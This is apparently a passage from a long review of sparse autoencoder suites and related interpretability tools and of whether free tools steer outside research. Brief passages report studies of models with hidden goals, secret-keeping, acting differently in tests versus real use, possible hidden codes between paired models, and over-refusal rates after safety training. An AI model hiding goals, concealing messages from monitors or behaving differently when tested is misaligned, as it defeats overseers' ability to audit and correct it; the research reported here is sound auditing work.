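TopK doesn't penalise large values, so it doesn't favour the single latent over the pair. The older L1 penalty favours the single latent, because the values add up to 10 for the single latent and 12.5 for the pair. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. This helps explain why Paulo and Belrose had found SAEs trained with L1 more stable than those trained with TopK.

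The problem mostly doesn't affect Gemma Scope. In its SAEs, the share of variation missed outside the dominant direction is only a few per cent higher than the overall figure, and the most important latents in Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Gemma 2 were highly reproducible. In Gemma Scope 2, the share missed is about 2.1 times the overall figure, so an SAE that misses 10% of the variation overall misses about 21% of the part outside the dominant direction. In Qwen-Scope, a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, the ratio is about 99, mainly because the test included extreme activations that the SAEs weren't meant to handle. The Qwen-Scope team had removed such activations before training, and when Delisle and Tan excluded about 0.8% of activations from their test, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

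Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred, compared with between 4% and 39.5% before. Users of an existing suite can get a similar improvement without training by excluding from the ranking any latents that point partly along the dominant direction. Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary stable, since only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred even after the change. Retraining barely changed how well the latents detected concepts.

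A more radical proposal replaces the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes each latent's value in one step, regardless of whether another latent already accounts for the same part of the activation. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to working out whether rain or a sprinkler made the grass wet. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely. Their method adjusts all the latents over several steps, so that a latent that explains the activation well lowers the values of others that overlap with it. It also corrects for the slow learning of rare features.

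Vafaii and colleagues' method matched Gemma Scope's SAEs at sparse probing on Gemma 2 2B after about 6 million training tokens, whereas DeepMind had used 8 billion. It also kept improving up to 524,000 latents, while the other designs levelled off. If this holds for other models, a university group could train a good dictionary without DeepMind's budget. But the researchers compared their method only with SAEs and other sparse-coding methods, not with the linear probes that beat Gemma Scope.

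## Tools released after the decision: Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Anthropic's tools

On 19 December 2025, almost nine months after deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs, Google DeepMind released a much larger suite called Gemma Scope 2. It covers all five sizes of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. Google DeepMind trained over a trillion parameters for the project and stored about 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much as for the first suite. Storing that much data would cost about $2 million a month at Google Cloud's public prices.

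| Tool | Layers | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites, with widths of 16,000 and 262,000 | Every layer | All ten |
| Transcoders with the same widths | Every layer | All ten |
| More widths and sparsity levels, up to 1 million latents in the residual stream | Four layers | All ten |
| Crosscoders | Four layers together | All ten |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All layers together | 270M and 1B, base and chat |

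Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders are for concepts that a model spreads over several layers. A crosscoder is an SAE that rebuilds the activations of several layers at once. In DeepMind's version, each latent reads one layer and helps to rebuild that layer and the later ones. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLPs, so each latent needs a separate direction for every layer it writes to. A 20-layer model would need 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 sets of directions instead of 20, which is presumably why DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes.

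DeepMind also trained some of the Gemma Scope 2 tools from several random seeds, so researchers can test whether the same latents appear in repeated training runs. They couldn't do this with the first suite.

### What DeepMind changed

Matryoshka training takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE has to rebuild an activation using its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to rebuild it as well as it can with only the first few latents, then with a larger group that includes those, and so on. In its general form, the loss is

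loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ × (number of latents that are on)

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

DeepMind used a version of this loss to reduce feature absorption. In the earlier example, the activation for "lion" was (3, 4), and the latent for words beginning with L stayed off because a "lion" latent could rebuild the activation alone. Suppose the first group contains only the L latent, with direction (1, 0). If the L latent activates for "lion", the first group rebuilds (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. If it stays off, the error is 25. The full dictionary can rebuild (3, 4) exactly in both cases. Absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.5, but it now adds 9 to the error.

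In the SAEs that Google DeepMind examined, early latents were active more often than later ones, as expected if general concepts come first. The technical paper includes no measurement of absorption itself.

The team added a strong version of the frequency penalty it had described in March 2025 to discourage latents that are active on a large share of tokens. In the SAEs the team checked, the penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. In Gemma 3 1B, rarer latents also scored slightly better for interpretability. But the team didn't test the earlier objection that some frequent latents might represent something real.

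DeepMind also changed how it sets the L0. The old penalty charged a fixed amount per active latent, which controlled the L0 only indirectly. For *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers had to pick transcoders from the first suite by hand, and in the first 11 layers their L0s ranged from 70 to 115. The new penalty has a target L\*:

penalty = λ × (2 / L\*) × (L0 − L\*)²

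With a target of 50, an L0 of either 40 or 60 costs 4λ, and an L0 of 100 costs 100λ.

The few chat SAEs in the first Gemma Scope were trained on text that included none of the model's replies. For Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind fine-tuned a copy of each base-model SAE on replies that the matching chat model wrote to prompts from two public collections. Based on the harmful-intent experiment, this may make the new SAEs better at tasks like detecting harmful intent, but not as good as a linear probe.

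Lieberum and colleagues had found the first suite's transcoders worse than its SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, each transcoder also comes in a version with a skip connection, a learned linear map straight from input to output. Suppose an MLP outputs half of its input, plus a fixed vector whenever the text mentions Korea. Without a skip connection, the transcoder needs latents that are active on most tokens to reproduce the halved input. With a skip connection, the linear map reproduces it, and a single latent can represent Korea. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) credits the idea to Nora Belrose. DeepMind found that transcoders with skip connections explained more of the output at the same L0.

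None of DeepMind's published tests of the suite compare it with a linear probe or another simple method. The technical paper lists as an open problem whether outsiders can find tasks for such comparisons. Its list of open problems drops two items from the 2024 list, a section on improving SAEs and a question about whether they find a model's "true" concepts. New questions include whether SAEs can reveal that a model is planning deceptively or pursuing a hidden goal. The team writes that it is "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

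### Two announcements of one suite

In its announcement, Google DeepMind calls the suite "cutting-edge" and, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. It gives the example of a 27-billion-parameter model that helped find a possible cancer treatment, behaviour the tools might help explain, but acknowledges that it didn't train them on that model. It also says Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". It doesn't mention that the team had deprioritised SAE research, or that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes.

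The interpretability team's forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, is more open and much more informative for someone deciding whether to build a project on the suite. The team acknowledges the deprioritisation in the opening summary and links to the reasons for it. It claims only that Matryoshka training helps to reduce absorption. Its practical advice includes using the widest transcoders sparingly, because tracing circuits through them can take a lot of computing power.

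In the technical paper, the team explains the release by citing a surge of research using SAEs to study circuits and complex behaviour, and the encouraging quality of the work done with the first suite. It wants to speed up such research and extend it to more capable models. In the forum post, the team says only that it hopes the suite will be useful to the community. The release is consistent with the March decision, in which the team said it would keep SAEs as a tool.

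Other explanations are conjecture. The suite may have needed little of the team's time, since Callum McDougall did most of the work and DeepMind reused much of the first suite's training method and code. The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, so the project was well advanced before the team called for pragmatic research in December. Google may also have wanted to make Gemma 3 more attractive to researchers. But the suite also went beyond the old research programme, with cross-layer transcoders meant for the kind of circuit tracing that Anthropic published in 2025.

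### Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

Researchers outside DeepMind also released a free suite. In October 2024, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) described 256 SAEs and transcoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained at four positions in each of its 32 layers, with widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. The researchers worked at Fudan University and two other institutes in Shanghai, so at least one academic group had the resources to train a suite covering a whole model. They hoped that shared SAEs would save others from repeating the training and give researchers a "common language".

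He and colleagues trained the SAEs with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, choosing a threshold that kept the average number of active latents at k. This made sparsity easy to set in advance while still letting the number of active latents vary from token to token. They used public text, whereas DeepMind's training data were proprietary. Researchers have mostly used Llama Scope to check whether results from Gemma 2 also hold in another model, as Ferrando's and Kantamneni's teams did. The transcoders seem to have been hard to find, since a year later the team that studied key-value memories knew of none for Llama 3.1 8B.

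*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the suite that Alibaba's Qwen Team released that year for seven Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only one of the seven is a chat model. The suite has two residual-stream SAEs for every layer, 544 in total, but no transcoders.

The team argues that SAEs should be tools for developing models as well as studying them. One proposal is to use them to choose benchmarks. The researchers recorded which latents each benchmark's questions activated, on the theory that questions activating the same latents test the same skills. Across 17 benchmarks, their measure of repetition within a benchmark had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how few questions were needed to rank 26 model checkpoints. MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63% of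 the latents activated by GSM8K, a set of school problems. They conclude that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K, but this seems too strong because MATH didn't activate the other 37%. They don't compare the method with a simpler one, such as measuring how similar the questions' texts are.

They also built a classifier that labels a text toxic if any of a few chosen latents is active anywhere in it. On English text, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was above 0.90. Labelling every text toxic would have scored 0.67 on this balanced test set. The team chose the latents using 4,000 labelled texts per language, although a tenth of the toxic examples worked nearly as well. The team did not compare the classifier with a linear probe trained on the same texts. This is a serious omission because Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that SAE probes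 gave no gain on average, even with scarce data.

The test of safety training has better baselines. The researchers looked for safety-related latents that no example in the existing training data activated. They had a language model write new examples for those latents and kept the ones that activated them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on different mixtures of data:

| Safety examples | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Overall accuracy |
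|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new without SAE | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new chosen with SAE | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With the SAE, 8,000 examples did almost as well as 120,000. But all of the improvement came from refusing fewer harmless prompts, and the model complied with harmful prompts slightly more often. That could be worthwhile for a chatbot that refuses too much, but it isn't a straightforward gain in safety.

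Another experiment aimed to stop models switching language partway through an answer. The team found latents for the unwanted language and penalised high activity in them during fine-tuning. In one test of Qwen3 1.7B, this cut unwanted Chinese from 0.81% of answers to 0.22%, compared with 0.53% for the best alternative method. The advantage was much smaller in Qwen3 8B, with 0.66% for the penalty and 0.70% for the best alternative.

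The most inventive use is to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly. The team first tried steering models towards better answers for reinforcement learning, but steering couldn't supply correct reasoning and made the text less fluent. The team then steered the models towards repetition and trained them to avoid the resulting bad answers, which didn't need to be fluent. In all three models tested, repetition fell faster and further than in ordinary training. The comparison doesn't show whether the SAE was necessary, since copying a passage many times might also produce a useful bad example.

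### Anthropic's circuit-tracing tool

On 29 May 2025, two months after DeepMind's decision, Anthropic released a free library for drawing attribution graphs of open models. The first two models it supported were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The graphs for Gemma 2 2B use transcoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

The library replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders and holds its attention patterns fixed, so the direct effect of one latent on another is simple to calculate. Suppose a latent in layer 3 has a value of 2 and writes the direction (1, 0) to the residual stream. If a latent in layer 10 reads the stream with weights (0.5, 1), the earlier latent contributes 2 × (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1) = 1 to it. The library calculates these contributions for the latents active on a prompt and removes those with little influence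 on the output. Users can then change a latent's value to check whether the model responds as the resulting graph predicts.

Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built a website for exploring the graphs. The library's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a tutorial that runs on free online computers and a demo for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The demo has to use transcoders trained on the base model, a limitation that Gemma Scope 2 removes for Gemma 3.

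Other groups took up the method quickly. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, jointly repeated and extended the original research. A later version of the library added support for cross-layer transcoders, and Neuronpedia announced free ones for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model. According to Neuronpedia, researchers at Meta have since contributed transcoders, and another user, Michael Kenney, has searched the graphs for recurring patterns of connections.

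DeepMind's transcoders had thus helped launch Anthropic's tool, and DeepMind then designed much of Gemma Scope 2 for the same kind of analysis. On a sample prompt, DeepMind found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than ordinary ones to account for a given share of the influence on Gemma 3 1B's output. This matched Anthropic's earlier finding.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's next release used English descriptions of activations instead of a dictionary of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of language models trained together. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor estimates the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction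 is close to the original activation. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers, had also led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets.

This objective does not require readable English, so the two models could develop a code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the models probably did not rely on a hidden code.

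The descriptions can suggest explanations nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to look for a fault in the training data. They found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with answers left in the original language.

In an auditing test, AI agents had to work out why a model had been trained to behave oddly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents using other tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. The comparison somewhat favours the new tool, because its verbaliser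 began as a copy of the misaligned model and so already contained some information about the motive.

The method takes a lot of compute. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. The descriptions also contain many false details, including quotations that aren't in the text. The researchers trust general themes more than specifics, especially themes that recur across several tokens.

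Anthropic released its training code and several trained pairs, including ones for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried giving a verbaliser the direction of an SAE latent instead of an activation. It sometimes produced a sensible label, though they call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it works. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) returned to the Taboo game, where describing the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the original model revealed the secret word in most cases. On detecting emergent misalignment, the method beat a baseline that didn't use the model's internals, but not the best methods for comparing models.

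Other outsiders doubt that the descriptions reveal much about a model's thinking. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Anurin, who found that the released verbalisers mostly summarise their input. A reconstructor for one model could use descriptions written for another, though its performance fell by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. That would be surprising if the descriptions were mainly about one model's internal processing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts Anthropic's evidence that something in Claude's activations distinguishes tests from real use. But a description can identify an activation without explaining what the model does with it, and each verbaliser reads only one layer.

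Bazzani and Mossing (2026) address some of these problems in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, though both have ties to Anthropic and Mossing helped develop the method. They tested Qwen3 8B on questions such as which historical period a passage came from. Qwen usually answered better from descriptions of its own activations than from the passage, so the descriptions contained knowledge that Qwen couldn't otherwise report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the passage alone, so a stronger model is a hard baseline to beat here too.

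Bazzani and Mossing improved most of their results by feeding activations from many layers to the verbaliser and by rewarding it for true claims briefly at the end of training. They also found that longer training could make the descriptions less useful. Scores for identifying historical periods and for revealing unwritten steps in mathematics rose early and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. DeepMind had a similar difficulty with SAEs in 2024. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbaliser replaces information an auditor would want with details that help the reconstructor more.

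## Whether released tools steer outside research

A company that gives researchers a free tool may influence what they study. Gemma Scope may have drawn people to SAEs who would otherwise have used another method. It may have drawn people to Google's Gemma models who would otherwise have studied Llama or Qwen. It may also have led outsiders to share DeepMind's enthusiasm for SAEs in 2024 and its doubts about them in 2025.

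### The evidence each claim needs

A rise in the number of SAE papers doesn't settle any of these. Suppose that in the year before a release, outsiders publish ten SAE papers on Gemma and 20 on other models. If they publish 18 and 12 the year after, the total is still 30. The suite may have moved people from other models to Gemma, but it hasn't increased the amount of SAE research. If they instead publish 18 and 20, the eight extra papers may come from people the suite drew to SAEs, but only if nothing else made SAEs more popular that year.

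The claim about conclusions is the hardest to test, because people can reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A student who gives up SAEs after reading that linear probes beat them is responding reasonably to an experiment. To show that DeepMind steered outside researchers, we would need a case where they followed its opinion further than the evidence justified.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested SAEs but also wrote that transcoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon. Two months later, Anthropic released its circuit-tracing library, which used DeepMind's own transcoders, and other groups soon adopted it. If outsiders had simply deferred to DeepMind's opinion, transcoder research should have slowed down. This is one example, and Anthropic is not a typical outsider, but it counts against the idea that the field did what DeepMind recommended.

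Outside research also influenced DeepMind. Three of the negative results it cited for its decision to deprioritise sparse autoencoders, those on probing, unlearning and steering, came from studies that used Gemma Scope.

### Lower cost and ready-made settings

The most obvious way a free suite can influence research is by saving money. In their abstract, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the high cost of training a full set of SAEs limited research outside industry. With a released suite, a researcher can start in minutes. Google DeepMind's page for the Gemma 3 4B chat model gives code that installs a package and loads a chosen SAE from the suite.

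Convenience can lead people to choose a method even when another would work as well. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the study of 113 probing datasets, wrote in a forum post that logistic regression could expose the same faults in datasets as SAE latents, but the SAE had been "practically considerably easier" because Neuronpedia and other tools already existed. The SAE also had some advantage as a method, since they thought their alternative would fail on some datasets, for instance if the misleading pattern was only the second or third most important one.

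DeepMind also recommends that users, for most purposes, choose the SAEs at four layers, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. It generally suggests a width of about 64,000 or 256,000 and a medium L0, between 30 and 60. This advice helps beginners, who would otherwise face hundreds of options. But if most people follow it, they will learn little about the other layers.

Something similar has already happened in research on unlearning. Farrell and colleagues used an SAE at layer 3 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a later method called Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which first decides whether an input calls for intervention, also used an SAE at that layer. Using the same layer makes the two methods easier to compare, but doesn't show whether either works elsewhere.

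### Gemma as the default model

The claim that the suite drew people to Gemma is the best supported of the three. DeepMind had said openly that it wanted Gemma 2 to be the best model family for this kind of research. Cywiński and colleagues, who studied how to extract secrets, chose models that already had public SAEs. AxBench took its 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so the suite determined the benchmark's concepts as well as its choice of models.

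Gemma 2 was also common in the six cases that Lamsiyah and colleagues documented in detail. Five of the cases used real language models, and four of those five used a Gemma 2 model. The cases illustrate particular arguments and are not a random sample, so the proportion across the whole field could be quite different.

Researchers have kept using Gemma 2 long after Google released Gemma 3. In *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, Liu and Han (2026) published components for Gemma 2 2B that they found with independent component analysis, an older statistical method. They present the method as a way to interpret a language model without training another dictionary. They fitted it on 1 million tokens, whereas DeepMind trained each Gemma Scope SAE on at least 4 billion. The method doesn't need Gemma Scope, but they still applied it to a two-year-old model that SAE researchers knew well.

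Gemma 2 2B also appeals to researchers because it is free, small enough to run on a modest chip, and familiar from earlier papers, which makes new results easier to compare. But part of that familiarity presumably comes from the SAEs, so a suite of SAEs can keep researchers on a model even after they stop using the suite.

### Questions, courses and mentors

DeepMind also published 25 open questions with Gemma Scope, and some later studies address nearly the same questions. Wu and colleagues compared steering with and without SAEs, and Balagansky and colleagues tried to match latents between layers. But researchers could easily have thought of both questions without the list. To show that the list made a difference, someone would have to find authors who say they used it, or show that work on the listed questions grew faster than work on similar questions that Nanda left out.

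The list didn't limit what researchers studied. One of the most damaging tests of SAEs was a study that compared them with linear probes, which the list didn't mention. Nanda, who wrote the list, also helped write that study.

Courses can influence people before they have settled on a method. ARENA, which teaches technical skills for AI safety research, based some of its material on the 2024 suite, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the course will switch to the new one. Its students will therefore practise on Gemma 3 with DeepMind's SAEs, and some will probably use the same tools in their first projects. Measuring the course's influence would require comparing its students with people of similar background who learned elsewhere.

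Mentorship influences research more directly, because a mentor can suggest a question, advise on the method and help write the paper. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did their probing study through MATS, a 12-week programme that offers some participants another 6 to 12 months. Engels was the project's MATS fellow, and he and Kantamneni worked in the group that Nanda mentored. Rajamanoharan, Nanda's colleague at DeepMind, was also a co-author.

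Kantamneni and Engels may have picked up their mentors' hopes for SAEs, but those hopes didn't determine their result. They wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but several times they found a promising result, looked for a stronger baseline, and saw the advantage disappear. They may have learned this habit from their mentors, in which case DeepMind influenced how they tested SAEs more than what they concluded. They still thought it reasonable to work on a more ambitious form of SAEs, as long as people didn't confuse that with believing that the current ones were useful.

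It is hard to separate outside researchers from the companies. The two students were already close to one company when they worked on their probing study, and they later published with two. Engels co-authored DeepMind's call for pragmatic interpretability in December 2025, and Kantamneni helped lead Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders.

Nanda's mentorship directly reached only a small part of the field. Of the roughly 150 works that Lamsiyah and colleagues draw on, nine list him as an author, but these include the papers on JumpReLU, Matryoshka SAEs, transcoders and the 113 probing datasets, which many other researchers have built on or argued with. He also co-wrote *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Marks, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), which came with more than 200 free SAEs. Researchers who use that benchmark to compare new designs rely on standards he helped set, even if they have never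 met him.

### What the counts show

None of the available counts measures the suite's influence well. Hugging Face, which hosts Gemma Scope, often reports a model's download count, but it doesn't track downloads on its main page for Google DeepMind's second suite. Its page for the first paper listed eight models that cite the paper, which is too few to cover even DeepMind's own uploads, since Lieberum and colleagues' landing page links to nine collections of SAEs.

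Citations can mislead about how much a tool is used, because many papers cite a tool without using it and some use or discuss it without citing it. Lamsiyah and colleagues, for example, discuss several studies that used Gemma Scope, but their reference list doesn't include the paper that introduced it.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers use light tools such as steering and probes on practical safety problems. This area is related to SAE research, but the figure isn't an estimate of SAE research itself. It also doesn't measure how many people followed DeepMind's advice, since the review includes Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden goal, which came out months before DeepMind gave that advice. The review's list of names includes Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David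 Chalmers, so it shouldn't be read as a list of the people doing this work.

The best available count comes from a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, who collected 199 records up to 12 October 2026, merged duplicates and kept 138 studies. Of these, one is from 2023, 18 are from 2024, 53 are from 2025 and 66 are from 2026.

The researchers warn that these numbers, which appear to show rapid growth, are "not a publication-growth curve". They searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, so the numbers understate 2023. They also dated each study by the version they cite, often the one in conference proceedings. Their reference list therefore puts OpenAI's June 2024 paper under 2025, and Heap and colleagues' 2025 paper under 2026. Anyone who used these dates to see what happened after March 2025 would count many studies finished before then.

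The subjects of the studies also changed. The survey has 13 more studies from 2026 than from 2025, and studies of speech, images and other media account for ten of those 13. Gemma Scope is less likely to have prompted studies of these media, because DeepMind trained it on models that process only text.

The survey gives better evidence about how much researchers depend on ready-made SAEs. It labels each study by how it obtained and used its dictionary. A study can have several labels, so the counts can't be added together. But 64 of the 138 studies used or compared an existing dictionary and also examined its latents or their quality, so at least 46% relied on an existing dictionary to some extent.

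Among studies that edited a model or built a system with SAEs, 55 used an existing dictionary. At most 19 have any of the survey's other labels for how a dictionary was made or replaced, such as a new training objective. People who apply SAEs therefore seem mostly to use existing dictionaries, while a separate group works on better designs. This fits the idea that free suites support a lot of research, but the published totals don't separate Gemma Scope from Llama Scope or other sources. The survey's online register lists the model for each study, which would allow a rough count of those that used Gemma.

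Some outside researchers evidently kept working on SAEs after DeepMind deprioritised them. The reference list includes at least ten preprints about SAEs first posted between June and September 2026, more than a year after DeepMind's decision. Their subjects include hidden triggers in language models, refusals, search engines and images. We can't tell from the dates alone whether these researchers had good reasons of their own or continued because the tools were there.

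### Interest that was already there

Many researchers were interested in SAEs well before DeepMind released Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues mention "recent excitement" about the method in the first lines of their summary. In early 2025, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that SAEs had been the "hot topic" of the field for a year and a half, which dates the start to the autumn of 2023, when Cunningham, Bricken and their colleagues published their papers.

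Posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish early results, show the same thing. Its *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page lists an introduction to the method from June 2024, a study of GPT-2 small from early July, and four posts from 1 to 5 August, within a week of Gemma Scope's release. Most of the work behind those four posts must have begun before the release, so simply comparing August with June would wrongly credit it to the suite.

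Anthropic and OpenAI were also promoting SAEs. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration and OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 both came out less than three months before Gemma Scope. A student who took up SAEs that autumn might have done so because of Anthropic's demonstration, then used Gemma Scope because it was free. In that case, DeepMind's release would have influenced the student's choice of model but not the choice of method.

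Other free suites followed quickly, including Llama Scope in October 2024. If DeepMind had never released Gemma Scope, some of its users would probably have used those instead. Counting Gemma Scope's users therefore overestimates its effect on the field, perhaps by a lot.

### Free mice

Economists have studied a similar question in genetics, where they could much better separate a tool's effect from interest that already existed. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) examined what happened when researchers gained free access to certain genetically engineered mice.

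The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers turn a gene on or off in one type of tissue, and Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. DuPont required costly licences and claimed a share of anything researchers later developed using the mice. In 1998 and 1999, it reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that ended these demands for academic research. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit, could then supply the mice to academics under a simple free licence.

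Nearly every engineered mouse has a paper that first described it, and researchers who use the mouse usually cite that paper. The economists collected 2,223 of these papers, published between 1992 and 1998, and more than 500,000 citations to them up to 2006. About a tenth of the papers described mice that the agreements opened up. The rest described mice that the agreements didn't affect, and served as a comparison.

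The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose papers on the opened mice go from 20 citations a year to 30, while papers on the other mice go from 20 to 25. Citations to papers on the opened mice grew by a factor of 1.5, but general interest in mice grew by a factor of 1.25. Dividing the two gives 1.2, so the agreements raised citations by 20%. The economists' calculation also accounts for each paper's age and quality.

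The 2008 paper put the effect at 21%. Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, a set of lecture slides, gave later estimates from a somewhat different sample:

| Citations to papers on the opened mice | 2008 estimate | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | +21% | +30% |
| First few years | +15% | +22% |
| Later years | +32% | +43% |
| From new senior authors | +18.5% at first, +36% later | +38% |
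| From senior authors who had cited the paper before | No clear change at first, +21% later | No clear change |
| With new keywords | +25% | +26% |
| With only old keywords | No clear change | No clear change |
| In new journals | +24% | +38% |
| In journals that had cited the paper before | No clear change | +20% |

Most of the increase came from people who hadn't used the mouse before, and much of it concerned subjects that nobody had used the mouse to study. In the version published in 2016, Murray and colleagues also conclude that openness brings in new researchers and leads them to explore more varied directions. If free SAEs have the same effect, they should broaden research.

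The two agreements also had different effects. Before 1998, most academics could hardly get Cre-lox mice. Once they could, citations in basic research journals rose by 78%, while citations in applied journals fell by 21%. Researchers already had informal access to Onco mice, but they risked a legal claim if they found something commercially useful. For those mice, citations rose by 56% in applied journals and didn't clearly change in basic ones. Gemma Scope is more like the Cre-lox case, since most academics had no comparable SAEs for a modern model. If the comparison holds, its release should lead to more exploratory work, although the Cre-lox result rests on only 52 mice in the 2008 sample and 28 papers in the later one.

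The evidence for more varied research is also weaker than the table suggests. Aghion reports another version of the analysis that checks whether citations to the opened mice were already following a different trend. They weren't, which supports the main result. But in this version, citations immediately jump by only about 15%, then grow about 5% a year faster than before. The extra growth is nearly the same for new authors (5.2% a year) as for old ones (4.6%). The evidence that free access increased research is therefore stronger than the evidence that it mainly attracted newcomers.

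The study also can't show what the researchers would have done otherwise. Suppose there are 100 mice, each with 20 citations a year, and an agreement opens up ten of them. Each of the ten gains four citations a year, all from people who would have used the other 90, which lose about 0.4 each. The comparison then shows an effect of over 20%, although the total amount of research hasn't changed. In the same way, a wide variety of research on Gemma could come at the expense of research on other models or with other methods.

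A cancer researcher can use an Onco mouse to test almost any theory of cancer, whereas an SAE is built on the theory that language models represent concepts as directions and use only a few at a time. Researchers may ask many different questions with an SAE and still take that theory for granted. DuPont also had no obvious interest in what academics concluded from its mice, and it published no list of open problems with them.

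### A hacked games sensor

Another comparison is Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor sold for a games console. Hackers soon found out how to connect it to ordinary computers, and motion sensing suddenly became very cheap for researchers who needed it. Teodoridis used this event in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* to study how the cost of technology affects who works together.

Before the hack, a team that wanted to use motion sensing did best to include a specialist in it. The hack made motion sensing much cheaper, which partly removed the need for these specialists. It also made it easier for specialists from other areas to join by collaborating with generalists who knew several fields. The resulting work combined ideas from a wider range of subjects.

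Free SAEs may have had a similar effect. Someone who studies grammar or medical records can download an SAE without knowing how to train one, though they may need a colleague who understands language models. The survey includes work on tense, Italian, medical coding and the similarity of companies. But several of these researchers trained their own dictionaries, and the survey doesn't record what they had worked on before. To test the comparison, someone would have to check the researchers' earlier publications to see whether free suites brought in people from other fields.

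The Kinect study can isolate a tool's effect much better than any study of Gemma Scope could, because the hackers chose the date of the hack and had no reason to wait for academic interest in motion sensing. DeepMind released Gemma Scope partly because interest in SAEs was already rising, so any simple comparison of research before and after the release would exaggerate its effect.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

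The second suite offers a better chance than the first to test whether released tools steer outside research. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, but DeepMind didn't publish SAEs for it until December, so for nine months researchers could study the model but had no complete suite for it. Someone could count the SAE studies of Gemma 3 before and after December, allowing time for people to do the work, and compare the change with the change in studies of Gemma 3 that didn't use SAEs and with the changes for a similar model that had no new suite.

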